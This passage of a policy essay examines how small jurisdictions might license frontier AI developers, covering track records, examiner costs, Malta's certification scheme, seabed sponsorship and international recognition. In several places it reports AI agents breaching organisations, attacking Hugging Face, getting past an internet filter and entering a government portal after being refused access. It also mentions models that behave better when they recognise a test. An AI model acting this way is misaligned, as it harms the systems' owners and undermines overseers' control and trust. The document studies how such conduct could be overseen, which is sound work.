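Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. The careful developer will get through five years without a disaster 95 per cent of the time, and the careless one 59 per cent of the time. After five clean years, a licensor that initially thought the developer equally likely to be careful or careless could be only 62 per cent confident that it was careful. Twenty clean years would raise that to 87 per cent.

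No developer has been releasing frontier models for close to twenty years. The chance of a disaster also changes from year to year, because each model can do things the last one could not. Handling a weak model safely therefore doesn't show that a company can handle a stronger one.

Smaller incidents happen more often, so a licensor can learn more from them. It could ask how many there were, how quickly the developer noticed them, whom the developer told and what it changed. But the licensor can only learn from incidents that somebody has discovered and reported.

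### The public record on 1 July 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, agents from at least two frontier developers accessed real systems without authorisation.

| Developer | What its agents did | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breached three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July |
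| OpenAI | Probed American government websites | Summer | By 25 September |
| OpenAI | Got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

The Anthropic breaches happened during security tests that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the July attack, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives those of the September incident.

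A licensor checking the public record on 1 July would have found none of this. Anthropic's breaches had begun in April, but the public would not hear of them for another month, and OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. The licensor would have known about the jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor but that led to the American export order in June. It might well have marked Anthropic down for the jailbreak and given it full marks for keeping its agents under control.

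Access to Anthropic's internal records would have helped only if someone had known to check the logs of those particular tests. A licensor can ask a developer to disclose everything it knows about its own incidents, but that disclosure would leave out any incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

The July attack shows how much a developer's public record can depend on the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A less capable victim might never have noticed the attack, or might have told no one, and OpenAI's public record would then have looked better.

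### Why counting incidents rewards developers that don't look

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One monitors its agents closely, finds eight and reports all eight. The other finds three and reports two. A licensor that counted reports would conclude that the second developer was four times as safe, and the first would learn that close monitoring counts against it in licensing.

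The licensor could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. If the penalty for an incident it discovered were ten times the penalty for one the developer reported, the developer would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 10 per cent. The American aviation regulator goes further and usually waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA.

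Aviation regulators have other ways to find out, though, including radar, air traffic controllers and flight recorders that the pilot doesn't control. An AI developer runs nearly all the monitoring of its own agents. It also can't report incidents it hasn't found, however lenient the reporting rule, so the licensor would have to require a certain amount of monitoring and check that it was done. That would mean inspecting the developer's current practices, which is a much bigger job than reading its record.

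Relying on track record also favours established companies. A laboratory founded last year by senior researchers has no record, however careful they are. If Bermuda accepted only developers with three years of frontier releases, it would shrink an already tiny pool of applicants. A staged licence like Bermuda's for crypto firms would let a new developer build a record under supervision, although the developer might prefer a jurisdiction that gave it a full licence immediately.

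I would still want a licensor to ask about track record, mainly because the answers can disqualify an applicant. A licensor can learn a good deal about a developer's managers from evidence that the developer lied to a regulator or hid a serious incident, and much less from a clean record.

### Which standards could the licensor apply?

The cheapest approach would be to hold each developer to its own published safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have roughly similar ones. Each lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and commits the company to test for them and add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level.

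The frameworks name and define those levels differently, so passing one company's test doesn't mean passing another's. The companies also write and revise their own frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A licensor that only checked whether Anthropic was following its own policy would have found it equally compliant before and after the change.

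Gibraltar could write the developer's framework into the licence as it stood on the day of the application and require the developer to get permission for later changes. But a developer with an ambitious framework would then take on heavier duties than one with a vague framework, which would give applicants a reason to publish a vague one before applying.

Licensors could use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, as a common standard. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to analyse severe risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, protect their models against theft and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

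A small licensor could adopt this chapter without hiring anyone to write rules, and a developer that had already signed the code could hardly object. But many of the code's requirements are for documents, so the licensor would still need people who could judge the quality of a developer's risk analysis.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer has five days from when it learns that its model was involved. If Anthropic did not realise until July what its models had done in April, the deadline would not have led to an earlier report. Under the code, developers must also arrange independent outside testing, unless they have searched for a qualified tester and failed to find one. Such testers are scarce, so this exception may apply more often than the drafters hoped.

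Testing a model gives better evidence than reading about it, but tests have weaknesses too. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may not have tried hard enough. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave better in a test than in use. Testers also need time, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave them from months to days. A licensor could insist on a minimum period, but it would be asking one of its few customers to delay a product while competitors with other licensors went ahead.

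### What a competent examiner would cost

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, is the best guide to what such work costs. It reports a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier developer. It also does a great deal of research that a licensor could read rather than repeat.

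A small jurisdiction with two licensees would need far fewer people. This is a rough guess at a minimum.

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 10 |
| Checking protection against theft and intrusion | 6 |
| Reviewing training, internal use of models and incident logs | 8 |
| Law, enforcement and administration | 6 |
| Total | 30 |

At £200,000 each a year, including pensions, travel and an office, 30 staff would cost £6 million. Another £4 million might pay for computing and for specialists in subjects such as virology. The total of £10 million is about 15 per cent of the British institute's budget, though a reasonable estimate could be half or double that amount.

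Even half that amount would be a lot for most small regulators. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), which has run a certification scheme for AI systems since 2019, spent about €2.5 million on administration in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023). At €1.15 to the pound, the estimate for the licensor is more than four times as large. MDIA employed an average of 25 people that year, at about €35,000 each including social security. It had trouble hiring experts even for its existing duties, so it paid outside professionals another €454,000, about half as much as it spent on its own staff.

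Funding is probably an easier problem than recruitment. Two frontier developers with budgets in the billions could each pay £5 million a year, so the licensor would need no government subsidy, although it would then depend on both of them. The 24 technical staff in the table would need skills for which frontier developers pay several times as much. Some could work from London or San Francisco, but the licensor would have to persuade the rest to move to an island with no other employer in their field. A few resignations would still leave gaps that a body of 30 could not cover, though one of more than 100 could.

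The workload would also be uneven. If both developers planned a release in the same month, ten testers would have to split up or make one company wait. That company would have good reason to complain, and officials would be under pressure to hurry.

### Hiring outside evaluators

A licensor without enough experts could hire them from organisations such as METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. This would be quicker than building a laboratory, and the licensor could buy a few weeks of very skilled work that it could not afford all year.

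Who chooses and pays the evaluator would matter a lot, as it did in the Gujarat audit experiment. The licensor could charge each developer a fixed sum, put the money in a fund and select the evaluator itself. METR has said it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. An evaluator can depend on access almost as much as on money, because it may lose early access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing report. A licence that required the developer to give access to whichever evaluator the licensor chose would reduce that risk.

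There are so few capable evaluators that several licensors would use the same ones. That might help, since Gibraltar and Bermuda could not easily compete on testing if the same people did the tests for both, though they could still compete on what they did with the results.

An export order like the one in June 2026 would shut out a Bermudian inspector but not an American evaluator working for Bermuda. The evaluator would still need special access if the developer had switched its models off for everyone, and might not be allowed to send Bermuda the technical details.

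The licensor would still need some experts of its own to decide what to test, recognise a poor report and defend a refusal against the developer's lawyers.

### Malta's AI certificate

Malta has tried something similar, although its scheme certified individual AI systems rather than the companies behind them. In October 2019 MDIA opened a consultation on what it called the world's first national AI certification programme. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) set out how the voluntary scheme would work.

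An applicant first sent MDIA a blueprint describing what its system was for, which data and algorithms it used, how accurate it was and how it responded to unexpected inputs. MDIA also checked whether the applicant, its administrators and its main shareholders were fit and proper. If MDIA was satisfied, it issued a letter of intent, and the applicant then hired a systems auditor to compare the system with the blueprint. MDIA reviewed the auditor's report and decided whether to grant a two-year certificate. A system already in use needed a further audit every year, and a new one needed its first follow-up audit within six months of going live.

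Applicants chose their auditors from a register. According to MDIA, the register had five auditors once Fact Technologies joined PwC, KPMG, BDO and STIS. Each had to have at least two experts in relevant technical subjects. MDIA limited the applicant's choice because it had to confirm, before work began, that the auditor was competent to examine the particular system. But the applicant still selected the auditor and could select a different one next time. MDIA's *Recognitions* still states that companies may engage any registered auditor.

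Other parts of the scheme would have been too weak for a frontier model. According to its summary of the law, MDIA did its own assessment partly by using the software "as would any user". The definition of AI was broad enough to include k-means clustering, a decades-old method of sorting data into groups. Each system needed a technical administrator who could step in if the system caused users a material loss or broke the law. MDIA could waive part of this requirement where the technology made intervention difficult, as long as the certificate recorded the gap and the applicant told its users. The waiver may be sensible for a blockchain program that nobody can alter after launch, but the ability to step in is one of the main things a licensor would want to confirm for a frontier model.

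The scheme required very little local presence beyond a contact for MDIA. An applicant who did not live in Malta had to appoint a resident agent who habitually lived there and had MDIA's approval, according to MaltaToday's *Malta’s journey towards becoming the world’s first Blockchain Island*.

MDIA's annual reports for 2022 and 2025 don't give the number of AI systems it certified, although the 2025 report counts 23 digital skills bootcamps and about 1,100 coding activities. The accounts suggest that certification was never a large business. MDIA earned €108,500 from its own operations in 2021 and €20,000 in 2022, while the government gave it €2.15 million and €2.4 million. The accounts don't break down the €20,000, so AI certificates brought in at most that amount in 2022. However, Camilleri Clarke's *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* reports that Kenneth Brincat, MDIA's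 chief executive, said in an interview shortly after his appointment that more and more businesses were asking for certification.

Brincat also explained that MDIA could not fine anyone, because certification was voluntary, and that Malta was short of people with AI skills. Companies had little to gain from applying, because no large market required the certificate. From April 2021 they could also see that the EU was preparing an AI law, so it made sense to wait and see what it would require. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) lists the scheme as inactive.

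Malta seems to have offered a moderately demanding certificate that hardly anyone needed, so a race to the bottom doesn't explain why so few applied. A stricter certificate would have cost more and might have attracted even fewer applicants, while a laxer one would have been worth less. A small jurisdiction that licensed frontier developers before anybody recognised its licence could have the same problem.

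MDIA also became friendlier to business. In its 2022 report, it said that it would rather work "with" innovative companies than "against" them by regulating their technology, and that it would put more emphasis on policy and guidance. That year it spent €428,000 on promotion, including publications and conferences, an amount equal to nearly half its staff costs. None of this is improper, since Maltese law requires MDIA to promote the country as a technology hub as well as check technology. But an AI licensor with both jobs would find it awkward to announce that it had refused a licence to a major developer such as Google.

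MDIA has since replaced its older voluntary certificates with a broader scheme. *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*, a government page, describes four levels, from a self-assessment to full certification. Companies can choose the level and what they want MDIA to assess. The page lists 5 days for vetting an application, 20 for assessing it and 5 for approval. Those 30 days may be enough for a small company's booking software but too few for a frontier AI developer.

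MDIA's *2025 Annual Report & Financial Statements* reports 44 employees, up by more than a third in a year. Malta made MDIA its lead authority for the EU's AI Act, with powers to enforce the act and impose penalties, so its main work on AI is now applying EU rules. MDIA also runs a sandbox where companies can develop new technology under guidance. The sandbox had ten active applications in 2025 and admitted two of them.

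An applicant under the newer scheme must have a "reasonable element of substance in connection to Malta". This sounds more demanding than having a resident agent, but the page does not define "reasonable".

### What economic substance rules require

Tax law has a better-developed test of local presence. In 2017 the EU found that some low-tax jurisdictions helped companies book profits where they did hardly any work, and it threatened to blacklist those that refused to change. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands all brought in very similar economic substance rules, which applied from 2019.

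The rules apply to companies in certain lines of business, including banking, insurance, shipping, fund management and intellectual property. Such a company must pass three tests. It must be run from the jurisdiction, which usually means enough directors meet there, know the business and keep proper minutes. It must carry out its core income-generating activities there. It must also have enough staff, spending and premises for those activities. Holding companies that only own shares face a lighter test, and some companies that own intellectual property must overcome a presumption that they fail.

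A company reports on itself each year, and the tax authority can ask for evidence. In Jersey the penalty for a first failure is up to £10,000. Repeated failures lead to much larger fines and eventually removal from the register. The authority also tells the tax authorities in the countries where the parent company and owners are based, which may deter the company more than the fine.

The EU enforced its side of the arrangement. It blacklisted Bermuda in March 2019 and removed it two months later, after Bermuda corrected its rules. It blacklisted the Cayman Islands in February 2020 over investment funds and removed them that October, after they passed further laws.

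It is much less clear whether the rules brought any real work to the jurisdictions. They took effect a year before the pandemic, while other international tax reforms were under way, so a change in hiring or in the number of registered companies could have several causes. All five jurisdictions are still large financial centres, so the rules did not drive the business away. Local firms sell the services of directors and administrative staff, along with office space. The rules generally allow a company to outsource its core activities to these firms if the work stays in the jurisdiction and the company supervises it. The rules probably created jobs at some companies, while others just paid a local firm.

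A frontier developer could satisfy rules like these quite easily. They require adequate staff for what the local company does, so a Bermudian subsidiary that only held the licence and dealt with the regulator might need five people and a meeting room, far less than FTX had in the Bahamas.

The idea of a core activity is more useful. A tax authority defines it as whatever earns the income, but an AI licensor could define it as the decisions that determine how dangerous the developer's work is. The licence might require the executive who can stop a training run or delay a release to live in Bermuda and have the technical means to do so without asking anyone in California. This would create only a handful of jobs, far fewer than a finance minister would want, but the supervisor could question someone with authority over those decisions.

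A developer could still formally satisfy the rule by appointing an executive who always agreed with headquarters. Minutes and employment contracts would not reveal this. The licensor could look for occasions when the executive had refused something and headquarters had accepted the refusal. If there were none after several releases, either the developer had proposed nothing that warranted refusal or the executive had no real authority.

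Local presence is by far the easiest of the three criteria to verify, and it brings jobs and rent to the licensor's economy. A small regulator short of experts would therefore be tempted to give it a lot of weight, even though the size of a developer's office is poor evidence of safety.

### The states that sponsor seabed miners

Small states already vouch for foreign companies in deep-sea mineral exploration, a risky industry that operates far from their shores. Under the Law of the Sea convention, minerals on the deep ocean floor beyond national waters belong to humanity. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) grants contracts to explore for them, and a private company needs a member state to sponsor it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must effectively control it. In practice, the ISA has accepted registration in the sponsoring state as sufficient,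 much as countries have done with the "genuine link" requirement for ships.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored a local subsidiary of a foreign mining company, and Tonga sponsored another. Nauru worried that it might have to pay for an environmental disaster it could not afford. At its suggestion, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) asked the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states were responsible for.

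The chamber answered in February 2011 that a sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, but does not guarantee that the company will cause no damage. A contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor needs laws, administrative procedures and active supervision, and must take more care when the risk is greater. It must also apply the precautionary principle and see that the company assesses the environmental impact. The sponsor is liable only for damage that results from its failure to meet these duties, so victims may go uncompensated if the sponsor has met them and the company can't pay. The chamber suggested that a trust fund might compensate victims in such cases.

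Nauru had hoped for more lenient treatment as a developing country. The chamber refused on most points, because companies from rich countries could otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation. It warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards.

The opinion describes fairly well what an AI licensor ought to do, including taking more care when the danger is greater. But the chamber was interpreting a treaty that binds the sponsors, and no comparable treaty covers AI. If Gibraltar supervised a developer carelessly and someone used the model to attack a hospital in Brazil, the Brazilian government would have no equivalent tribunal to hear its claim. Liability would also do little to deter a state that could never pay, such as Nauru, whose economy produces less in a year than a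 large oil spill can cost.

Sponsorship has also given the company some influence over the sponsor's diplomacy. The Canadian firm now known as The Metals Company took over the subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the seabed rules that gave the ISA two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining, which the company was eager to begin. Many other governments thought the deadline reckless, and the ISA missed it. Nauru also wanted the royalties, so it may not have been acting under pressure. In a small AI licensor, the finance ministry and the largest licensee might likewise want the same outcome from international negotiations.

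In March 2025 The Metals Company said it would seek permission from the United States instead. America has never joined the Law of the Sea convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April President Trump signed an order to speed up such permits, and days later the company's American subsidiary applied for one. The head of the ISA objected that no state could lawfully authorise mining in the international seabed outside the convention. In July the ISA's council asked its legal and technical experts to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

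The company still had small sponsors when it turned to Washington. Nauru and Tonga both signed revised agreements with it that year. It turned to Washington because the international rules were unfinished and a large country was willing to let it start sooner. Nauru had sponsored exploration for more than a decade and had its own seabed law and regulator, but it had no way to keep the company in the international system that gave Nauru's sponsorship its value.

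## Would large markets accept the licence?

Like Nauru's sponsorship, a Gibraltar AI licence would have value only while other governments accepted it. The government of a large market could ignore the licence and apply its own rules, as Britain has done with online gambling since 2014. It could also recognise the licence with conditions, or exclude developers from jurisdictions it distrusts, much as European ports ban ships that keep failing inspections.

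If large markets ignore the licence, it gives a developer no access to their customers. A lax licensor then does little damage in those markets, because the developer still has to meet their rules. If they recognise the licence, developers have a reason to look for the cheapest one those markets will accept. If they exclude developers licensed by lax jurisdictions, developers who want to sell there have a reason to avoid those jurisdictions. So far, large markets recognise no foreign licences, but none exists yet for them to recognise.

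### The rules that apply wherever a developer holds its licence

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer based elsewhere must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the EU's AI Office. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

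Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models. It can examine a model itself, require the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Gibraltar licence would not exempt a developer from any of this. The developer could offer a Gibraltarian inspector's report as evidence, but the AI Office could disregard it.

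A Maltese licence would not help either, although Malta is in the EU. The act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, so no national supervisor can give a developer a passport like those crypto firms get. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, call this centralisation wise because national regulators would struggle to recruit people able to supervise these companies. Centralisation also prevents member states from competing to offer frontier developers lenient supervision.

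The act does allow recognition for another group of products, high-risk AI systems, which include some that employers use to choose staff. Testing bodies in another country may assess these systems if the EU has first made an agreement with that country. But this applies only to particular AI systems.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but the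 law has no similar provision for foreign rules.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It too makes no allowance for a foreign licence.

Federal law may override these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress appears not to have passed a federal replacement by the autumn of 2026. If it overrode the state laws without setting a federal safety standard, a developer would have fewer rules to meet in its largest market, but a Gibraltar licence would still give it no extra access.

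### Australia's six duties

Australia announced its own rules in November 2026 after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. On 18 June the agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The site had refused the agent access several times, and once inside, the agent could read non-public files and write data to an internal server, according to dpa-AFX's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* (2026). Investigators have found no sign that it took personal information. OpenAI told the government only in September, in an email to a public mailbox, and later apologised.

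On 10 November ministers published a joint release, *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents*. They proposed six duties, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. A frontier AI company would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
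- allow independent evaluation of them
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish its safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

According to the release, the duties would "apply to all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. It makes no exception for companies licensed by another country. But ministers have not yet decided which companies count as frontier developers, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027.

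Australia may still recognise some foreign safety work. A parliamentary committee's final report suggested giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related bodies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An evaluation by Britain's institute might then count in Australia.

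This is the closest thing to recognition that any of these governments is considering, and it favours countries that have an institute. Singapore was the only one of the network's ten founding members in 2024 that resembled a small jurisdiction, and neither Gibraltar nor Bermuda was a member. A small licensor that wanted Australia to accept its work would probably need testers whom the other institutes respected, and a licensing law alone would not provide them.

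| Law or plan | Which developers it covers | What it accepts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Nothing that replaces EU supervision of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Those training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | Equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, if the state designates them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers whose frontier models are developed or used in the state | No foreign licence |
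| Australia's plan | Frontier companies that wish to operate there | Perhaps evaluations through other countries' safety institutes |

### The case for recognising someone else's work

Separate rules stop a developer from shopping for a lax licence, but they are expensive to apply. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a choice between regulatory arbitrage and regulatory fragmentation, in which companies face different and perhaps conflicting demands in every market. They predict that groups of countries with similar interests will try to harmonise their rules, but that their rivalry over AI will pull them towards isolation.

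The shortage of examiners matters more than the money. A small licensor with two licensees might need 24 technical specialists. Twenty markets that each hired as many would need 480, and most of those specialists would be repeating one another's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies of its kind, has a little over 100 technical staff. The developers' engineers would also have to answer the same questions twenty times.

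This is the best argument for recognising a foreign licence, but it doesn't clearly favour small jurisdictions. A large market could share the work with Britain or Japan, whose testers it already knows. Gibraltar would need to offer something those countries didn't, such as inspectors who spent all year at one developer.

Civil aviation has used a recognition threshold, set by treaty, since the 1940s. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a country must accept another's certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them meet the common minimum standards. French inspectors therefore don't need to certify every Brazilian airliner that lands in Paris. This arrangement also requires somebody to check that the issuing country applies the minimum standards in practice.

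### Certifying the jurisdiction

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each state would write those standards into its own laws and supervise its own developers. The organisation would then examine each state's oversight and decide whether to certify that jurisdiction. It would not certify companies or individual AI projects.

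The pressure to seek certification would come from trade restrictions. Members would ban imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that wanted to trade freely with members would have to restrict its trade with uncertified jurisdictions.

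Under this plan, a small licensor would risk much more than its licence fees. If Bermuda approved a dangerous developer and lost its certificate, every AI company there could lose access to members' markets. Honest companies there would have a reason to complain to the Bermudian government before that happened. This pressure would be stronger in an established hub with many companies than in a new one with a single company.

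The plan would also have to define which jurisdiction a model comes from. Suppose Bermuda licenses a company that trains its models in Texas. If a model comes from the place that licensed its developer, a developer in an uncertified country could avoid the trade ban by getting a licence from a certified island. If it comes from the place where it was trained, Bermuda's certificate is almost worthless to that developer. The organisation could prevent this evasion by requiring both places to be certified, but then Bermuda couldn't help a developer whose home country had stayed out.

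### What listing countries does to them

The proposal borrows from three existing bodies, including the International Maritime Organization. The closest parallel to its trade restrictions is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list while they carry out an agreed plan to fix them, and the worst on a black list. A grey listing imposes no sanctions by itself, but banks tend to look harder at payments to and from a listed country.

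Grey listing can greatly reduce the money flowing into a country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A 2016 study of payment messages by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before.

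A country often joins the list when its banks already have problems, so some of the money might have left anyway. Kida and Paetzold chose their statistical controls carefully, but they could not assign countries to the list at random.

Small financial centres respond when FATF lists them. In June 2000 FATF named 15 uncooperative countries and territories, most of them small. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama passed new laws and came off the list within a year. FATF grey-listed the Cayman Islands in February 2021, Malta in June 2021 and Gibraltar in June 2022. Malta left the grey list after a year, and the other two left within about three years.

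Whether money laundering has fallen is much less clear. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the whole international effort affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, though his figure is rough because nobody has a good count of criminal money. When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls, this plainly does more to get laws passed than to show whether they work. FATF noticed the problem and since 2013 has rated how well countries' controls work separately from the laws themselves. An AI organisation would have to do the same, since small licensors could quickly copy a strict rulebook without enforcing it.

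Aviation has better evidence of what inspectors do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities, including their laws, their staff and how they license and monitor airlines. In 2015 it publicly warned of a significant safety problem in Thailand, because the Thai regulator had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

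The United States also rates foreign aviation regulators itself. The Federal Aviation Administration began doing this in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. It passes or fails each country according to whether the country's regulator meets ICAO's minimum standards. Airlines from a country that fails can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

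Mexico lost the higher rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. In the meantime, its airlines could not expand into the American market, while American airlines could add flights to Mexico. Aeroméxico suffered for its regulator's failings, although the Americans had not found fault with the airline. This is unfair to airlines, but it gives them a strong reason to want a competent regulator at home.

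Some features of this system would suit AI. The American rating needs no new treaty, and the inspectors can examine the regulator's work without repeating every safety check. A large market could rate AI licensors in the same way. It could ask Gibraltar for the file on a licensed developer, retest some capabilities of the developer's model and see whether Gibraltar's regulator had found the same problems.

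But it would learn much less from each visit than aviation inspectors do, because there would be so few licensees to ask about. Flying has also become much safer for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed.

### Who would be listed, and who would stay out?

Governments decide who goes on these lists, and they don't treat all countries alike. FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for the transparency of company ownership in 2016 but has never grey-listed it. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not put Russia on either list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Each decision may have had good technical grounds, since the lists depend on many ratings. Even so, FATF seems unlikely to treat the Cayman Islands as leniently as it treated the United States.

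A list with the same bias, which deters only small countries, might be of some use if small countries were the ones licensing AI developers on laxer terms than everyone else. But a developer could then apply for a lax licence from a large country that nobody dared to list, as The Metals Company did when it turned from Nauru to the United States.

The larger objection is that the United States and China, which have most of the important developers, might refuse to join. If neither belonged to the organisation, its members would have to ban goods made with the help of American or Chinese AI. Customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had used an American model to design a pump. Even if they could, the ban would cover so many goods that it would hurt the members more than the countries they were trying to influence.

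In 2025, Ball saw no path to a global body overseeing advanced AI because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the decay of international institutions. He also doubted that an organisation could police even narrow limits without monitoring how people used AI worldwide. Trager's plan needs less surveillance because each state would supervise its own developers, but the rivalry between the two countries remains an obstacle.

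A House of Commons committee in Britain is more hopeful. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) announced an inquiry into how the country could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. That gives supporters of a convention a date to work towards, though no large country has yet offered to restrict trade with countries that stay out.

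A smaller club could begin without a treaty. The EU, Britain, Japan and Australia might agree to accept the same evaluations and to withdraw recognition together from a licensor that failed an audit. The club could require developers from licensors it did not recognise to undergo each member's own examination, instead of banning imports. This would be a milder penalty than exclusion and easier for members to impose.

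### Countries that mostly use AI

Most countries have many companies that adapt and use AI models but no frontier developer. Hacker and colleagues call these countries "deployer states" and think they can enforce their own rules on local businesses. A hospital or a software company is subject to local courts. There are many such companies, so none has OpenAI's bargaining power, and those that obey the law have a reason to report competitors that don't. Regulators can also more easily hire people who understand a finished product than people who can examine a frontier model.

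A country like Bermuda could therefore regulate how its insurers use a model without licensing the developer. I find this convincing for harms from ordinary local use, such as an insurer wrongly rejecting claims. It works less well when the developer sells directly to the public, because there is no local business to regulate. It also fails when the dangerous user is a criminal in another country.

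Hacker and colleagues accept that deployer states have little power over developers. They suggest these countries work together in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain approved standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so a country that helps write those standards can influence what developers do in Europe.

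Giving each country one vote on standards favours small states, but developers can send experts to the meetings for years, while a small government may have nobody to send. A standard can also describe a good safety test without giving anyone the right to enter a developer's offices and check that it was done. Taking part might give Bermuda some influence over the common rules, but it would not bring in licence fees.

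### Ball's competing certifiers

Large markets could also license private certifiers instead of accepting foreign governments' licences. Under Ball's 2025 proposal, an American legislature would create a commission to authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

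Ball wants several bodies because he expects a single regulator to become slower and more expensive over time. Competing bodies could try different methods, including AI systems that write safety tests or monitor developers continuously. They could also specialise, for example in open models or robots. He took much of this from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark on regulatory markets, in which companies must choose a private regulator but can switch.

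Developers that can choose their certifier and switch to another may look for the most lenient one, as Curaçao's casinos did with master licensees. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a certifier's authority if it finds that the certifier has ignored violations, and every developer that used that certifier then loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known for accepting careless developers.

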